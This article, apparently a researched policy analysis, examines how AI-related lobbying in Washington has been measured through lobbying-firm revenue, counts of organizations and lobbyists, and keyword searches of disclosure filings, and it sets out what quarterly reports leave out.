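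The rise is too large to dismiss, but some of it is probably relabeling. If a hospital system pays a firm $50,000 a quarter to lobby on Medicare, and the firm adds a line about AI in diagnosis to its report, AI-related revenue goes up by $50,000, even though the client is paying no more than before and the lobbyist may have done little extra work. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that there was "no such thing as an AI client" because "every client has AI embedded now." The more that is true, the closer AI-related revenue gets to all lobbying revenue in Washington.

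Some of the growth is easier to attribute to AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with big AI investments, paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, up more than 220 percent, and probably did so mainly to lobby on AI. BGR Group, one of the lobbying firms it hired, more than doubled its AI-related revenue that year.

### Two series that do not fit together

Oprysko's figure and the March analysis came from the same organization three months apart, but they are inconsistent and can't be put on one chart. A 36 percent rise to $53 million implies revenue of about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. But the March analysis called the $37.2 million that firms earned in the fourth quarter of 2025 a record, which it couldn't have been if they had earned $39 million earlier that year.

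The difference is probably bigger than those two figures suggest. In the March series, revenue for the first three quarters of 2025 totals about $93 million, an average of $31 million per quarter. If the first quarter was near that average, its revenue was about 25 percent higher in the analysis Oprysko used than in the older one.

Late or corrected filings could raise an old quarter's total a little, though hardly by that much. Bloomberg Government also does not seem to have started including in-house spending, because the amounts Oprysko gives for Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are all payments to outside firms. A longer list of keywords is more plausible, though this is a guess because her article does not describe a method. The March list did not include "data center", for example, and Oprysko's article names data centers first among the battles driving new business. Any change must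 have been recent, since Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) still used the $130 million total for 2025 on May 7.

The two series shouldn't be combined. A chart that joined them would show K Street's AI-related revenue rising by more than 40 percent between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and most of that rise would probably come from the change of series. The growth rates are safer to compare than the revenue totals, because each rate is calculated within a single series. The March analysis found growth of 38 percent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, close to the 36 percent Oprysko reported for the year to the first quarter of 2026.

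Even an accurate total doesn't show what the money was for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," but POGO noted in the same article that some of the companies favor more oversight. The $130 million also includes fees paid by industries that AI might hurt. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants Congress and the White House to protect copyright, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more than Anthropic or Apple.

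## Counts of AI lobbying, and what filings leave out

Several analysts have tried to measure AI lobbying by counting those who do it rather than adding up what they spend. The main counts come from Oprysko's Politico colleague Izaguirre, the Financial Times, and the watchdog groups OpenSecrets and Public Citizen, not from Oprysko. Analysts usually search the issue descriptions in quarterly reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and count the matches.

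The result depends on whether an analyst counts organizations, lobbyists, or lobbyist-client pairs. A lobbyist with five AI clients adds one to the count of lobbyists and five to the count of pairs. Because these counts don't involve fees, they are a useful check on the growth that Oprysko described, though they rely on the same forms.

### Organizations

Izaguirre found nearly 140 filers that mentioned AI in the first quarter of 2023, before the Senate hearings that May. More than 30 groups had mentioned it for the first time in that quarter or the one before. A little under half of the filers, 67, were technology companies, and the rest included 12 universities, 12 health care groups and 10 financial companies. AI lobbying had therefore spread well beyond the tech industry before OpenAI registered its first lobbyist.

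OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counts the organizations that lobby on AI each year. It searches for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. It found 460 organizations in 2023, according to *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story on ABC News. That was an increase of more than 190 percent, which implies about 158 in 2022. More than 330 of the 460 had not lobbied on AI the year before, though many may have been lobbying on other subjects for decades.

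The AP story's count of 462 organizations for 2024 covers only part of the year, because the story came out before that November's election, so it doesn't show a plateau. The full-year figure was 648, up from 458 in 2023, according to Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Tech Edition calls this a 141 percent increase, but the correct figure is 41 percent.

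The number of organizations lobbying on AI may have leveled off later. PYMNTS reported a Financial Times finding that more than 500 organizations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as in the first half of 2024. Washington lobbying firms' AI-related revenue was still rising quickly in 2025, so perhaps fewer organizations were starting to lobby on AI while existing clients spent more. Public Citizen's figures only partly support that explanation.

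### Public Citizen's series

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) is based on a search of House filings from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". The table gives the results, and its last column compares the report's count of lobbyists with OpenSecrets' count of all federal lobbyists.

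| Year | Clients | Lobbyists | Lobbyist-client pairs | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | 1,311 | 1,669 | 11% |
| 2021 | 283 | 1,269 | 1,617 | 10% |
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 1,672 | 11% |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 3,555 | 17% |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 4,792 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 6,110 | 26% |

In 2025, 26 percent of federal lobbyists worked for at least one client whose filings mentioned AI at least once that year. This figure does not measure the share of lobbying that was about AI.

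AI lobbying was flat until 2022 and took off in 2023, the same year lobbyists began to mention AI in Oprysko's quarterly rankings. An earlier Public Citizen report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), found that the number of lobbyists contacting the White House on AI-related issues rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when President Biden signed his executive order. The series ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the 36 percent rise in revenue that Oprysko reported for early 2026.

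OpenSecrets' narrower search found about half as many organizations lobbying on AI in 2022 as Public Citizen's did, so its growth rate for 2023 is about twice as high. But both counts rose by about 300 organizations in 2023 and about 200 in 2024. Those increases are probably more reliable than either group's growth rates.

Public Citizen's client count rose 95 percent in 2023, 38 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025. The 2025 increase of 200 clients is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' count, which was flat in the first half of that year. Both counts could be right if most of the new clients first appeared after June, or if many of them mentioned data centers but not AI.

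The average client had 5.5 AI lobbyists in 2022 and about 6 in each year since, so nearly all the growth in pairs came from additional clients rather than larger teams. Clients can spend more without adding lobbyists, and the largest AI developers clearly did. But Oprysko also reported more than 100 first-time clients in 2026, so the shift from new entrants to larger budgets was partial at most.

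### Why Public Citizen gave two totals for 2023

Cheng and Tanglis reported "more than 3,400 lobbyists" for 2023, and Tanglis and O'Grady reported "more than 3,500" for 2025. Judging by these headline figures alone, AI lobbying hardly grew in two years.

The 2024 report's figure of 3,410 is a count of lobbyist-client pairs. The same report lists 2,136 individual lobbyists, while the 2026 report, whose headline figure counts people, lists 2,210 for the same year. Tanglis and O'Grady attribute the 2026 report's higher numbers to the addition of data centers to the search. The number of individual AI lobbyists rose by 62 percent between 2023 and 2025.

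### New work or new wording

The main objection to all these counts is that a keyword match may reflect relabeling rather than new work. The same objection applies to the estimates of K Street's AI-related revenue.

Public Citizen's own figures give this some support. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by about 2,200, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only about 1,000, so the number who never mentioned AI must have fallen by about 1,200. Most of the growth in AI lobbying came from existing lobbyists who took up the subject or began to name it in their filings.

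The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51, and Walmart had 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among the 31 clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list. An organization with a large lobbying staff can rank high even if it mentions AI in only a few places, while a developer with a small staff ranks low even if that staff works on little else.

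Some keyword matches have little to do with AI policy. One *Lobbying Report* from April 2026 describes the issue only as "Engaging with a new custom AI platform." Four lobbyists contacted Congress and the Energy and Interior departments about it. This could be a sales pitch, but a keyword search would count all four lobbyists.

Searches also miss relevant work. Tanglis and O'Grady note that some filers who wrote "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying on data centers. Widening the search to catch them brings in more false matches, as Hillier found in *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post about AI lobbying data. "Safety" can refer to children online or to AI systems that escape human control. "Preemption", the term for federal law overriding state law, turned up mostly filings about financial institutions, because it became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025.

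A narrower complaint is that Public Citizen counts data centers and autonomous vehicles as AI. This has a small effect on the count, because 90 percent of the 2025 lobbyists named AI itself. Even if every lobbyist in the 2022 count had also named AI, the number doing so would have risen by about 140 percent in three years, compared with 168 percent for the full count. Data centers could matter more to the growth in 2025 alone, when the number of lobbyists who mentioned them rose from 153 to 406 and the full count rose by 469.

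The best evidence of new work is the growth in AI companies' lobbying, which can be measured without keywords. OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists before 2023, and by the second quarter of 2026 they were spending more than $3 million between them. POGO found that those two companies and Nvidia spent 61 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its dollar totals look too high, but the growth rate should be roughly right if it added up both years the same way.

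Some established organizations also hired lobbyists because of AI. The International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers, a trade group, hired the firm Radius Advocacy in late 2025. The association's chief executive, Caroline Sutton, told Bloomberg Government that the debates over AI had persuaded her to strengthen its presence in the United States. "Two years ago, I was not talking about AI issues," Greta Joynes, who leads the technology practice at Brownstein, told Bloomberg Government. "Now I talk about AI issues every day."

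The registrations and budgets support Joynes's account. AI lobbying has grown a great deal. The count of lobbyists probably overstates the growth, because it treats someone who mentions AI once a year the same as someone who works on nothing else.

### What a quarterly report leaves out

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the fourth quarter of 2025 is a good test of the disclosure system because the company has few interests apart from AI. OpenAI reported $890,000 in expenses and named four in-house lobbyists. Under the computer industry code, it listed "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The science and technology page is almost the same, with privacy in place of copyright. The copyright page lists only "Artificial intelligence, copyright". The lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments.

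The disclosure form has no line for the position a lobbyist argued, so a reader can't tell from the copyright page of OpenAI's filing whether the company wanted more protection for authors or less. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection, could have filed the same three words.

More detailed filings have the same gap. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 lists 25 items under the computer industry issue code alone, and many are named bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Readers can look up these bills, which makes the list much more useful than OpenAI's. But the usual description, "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", doesn't show whether Anthropic supports or opposes a bill.

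Varun Krovi, then a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the AP that offering to answer technical questions was a powerful way to build relationships "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". If he is right, some of the most effective lobbying would look vague even on an accurately completed disclosure form.

Filings don't split spending by issue, which matters little for OpenAI but a good deal for a company like Microsoft. Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000 in the fourth quarter of 2024. Hillier found AI listed in that filing alongside cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post, with patents and antitrust on other pages. The filing doesn't show whether AI took up most of the three lobbyists' time or only a few minutes.

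The problem grows when analysts add the filings together. Cheng and Tanglis cite an OpenSecrets finding that groups lobbying on AI spent $957 million on all issues in 2023. Bloomberg Government estimated, generously, that outside firms earned about $85 million from AI-related work that year. The two figures cover different sets of filings, but most of the $957 million clearly had nothing to do with AI.

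Lobbying filings leave out paid advice that stops short of lobbying, such as DLA Piper's help for Sam Altman before his 2023 testimony. TurbineOne, which makes AI for the military, gets advice on its AI messaging from Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 firms by AI-related revenue. Bloomberg Government found that Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees are not public.

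The LDA doesn't cover some efforts to influence policy. Tanglis and O'Grady point to PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. A consulting firm run by Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, represents the Data Center Coalition in PJM's talks with interested parties. Those talks could matter as much as a bill in Congress to a company that needs power for a data center.

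Quarterly reports also leave out political donations, which can be far larger than lobbying budgets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. That is about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Moore reported that Meta had put $65 million into political groups concerned with AI, and Anthropic $20 million.

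Lobbyists and their employers must disclose some contributions on a separate LDA form twice a year, but Brockman is not one of the four lobbyists on OpenAI's report. The Federal Election Commission keeps a fuller record of contributions. Anthropic registered a political action committee there in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The company's employees will fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each.

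### Lobbying for and against regulation

Counts of AI lobbyists, like the revenue totals, include both people who want more regulation and people who want less. Public Citizen found that clients other than corporations and their trade groups accounted for 18 percent of lobbyist-client pairs in 2025. In 2023 the 50 clients with the most AI lobbyists included the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions, and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Filings from Krovi's group, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, match the same keywords as Meta's.

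AI companies also disagree with one another. Bria AI, an Israeli company and a client of Radius Advocacy, has endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies over harm from their systems. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* reports that the Financial Times linked the increase in AI companies' lobbying in early 2026 to resistance to tougher rules and to efforts to shape rules on data centers and the testing of advanced models.

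Interviews show the overall direction of AI lobbying better than filings do, and they suggest that most of it opposes strict rules. The AP reported in 2024 that most AI lobbyists wanted to persuade Washington that fears of AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI law. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who works on AI, said he had not heard anyone defend the European approach.

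Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Some lawmakers and lobbyists told the AP much the same, citing the lack of progress on AI bills. But Congress was passing little legislation of any kind when Oprysko began covering the AI lobbying boom, and a count of lobbyists can't show how many AI bills would have passed without them.
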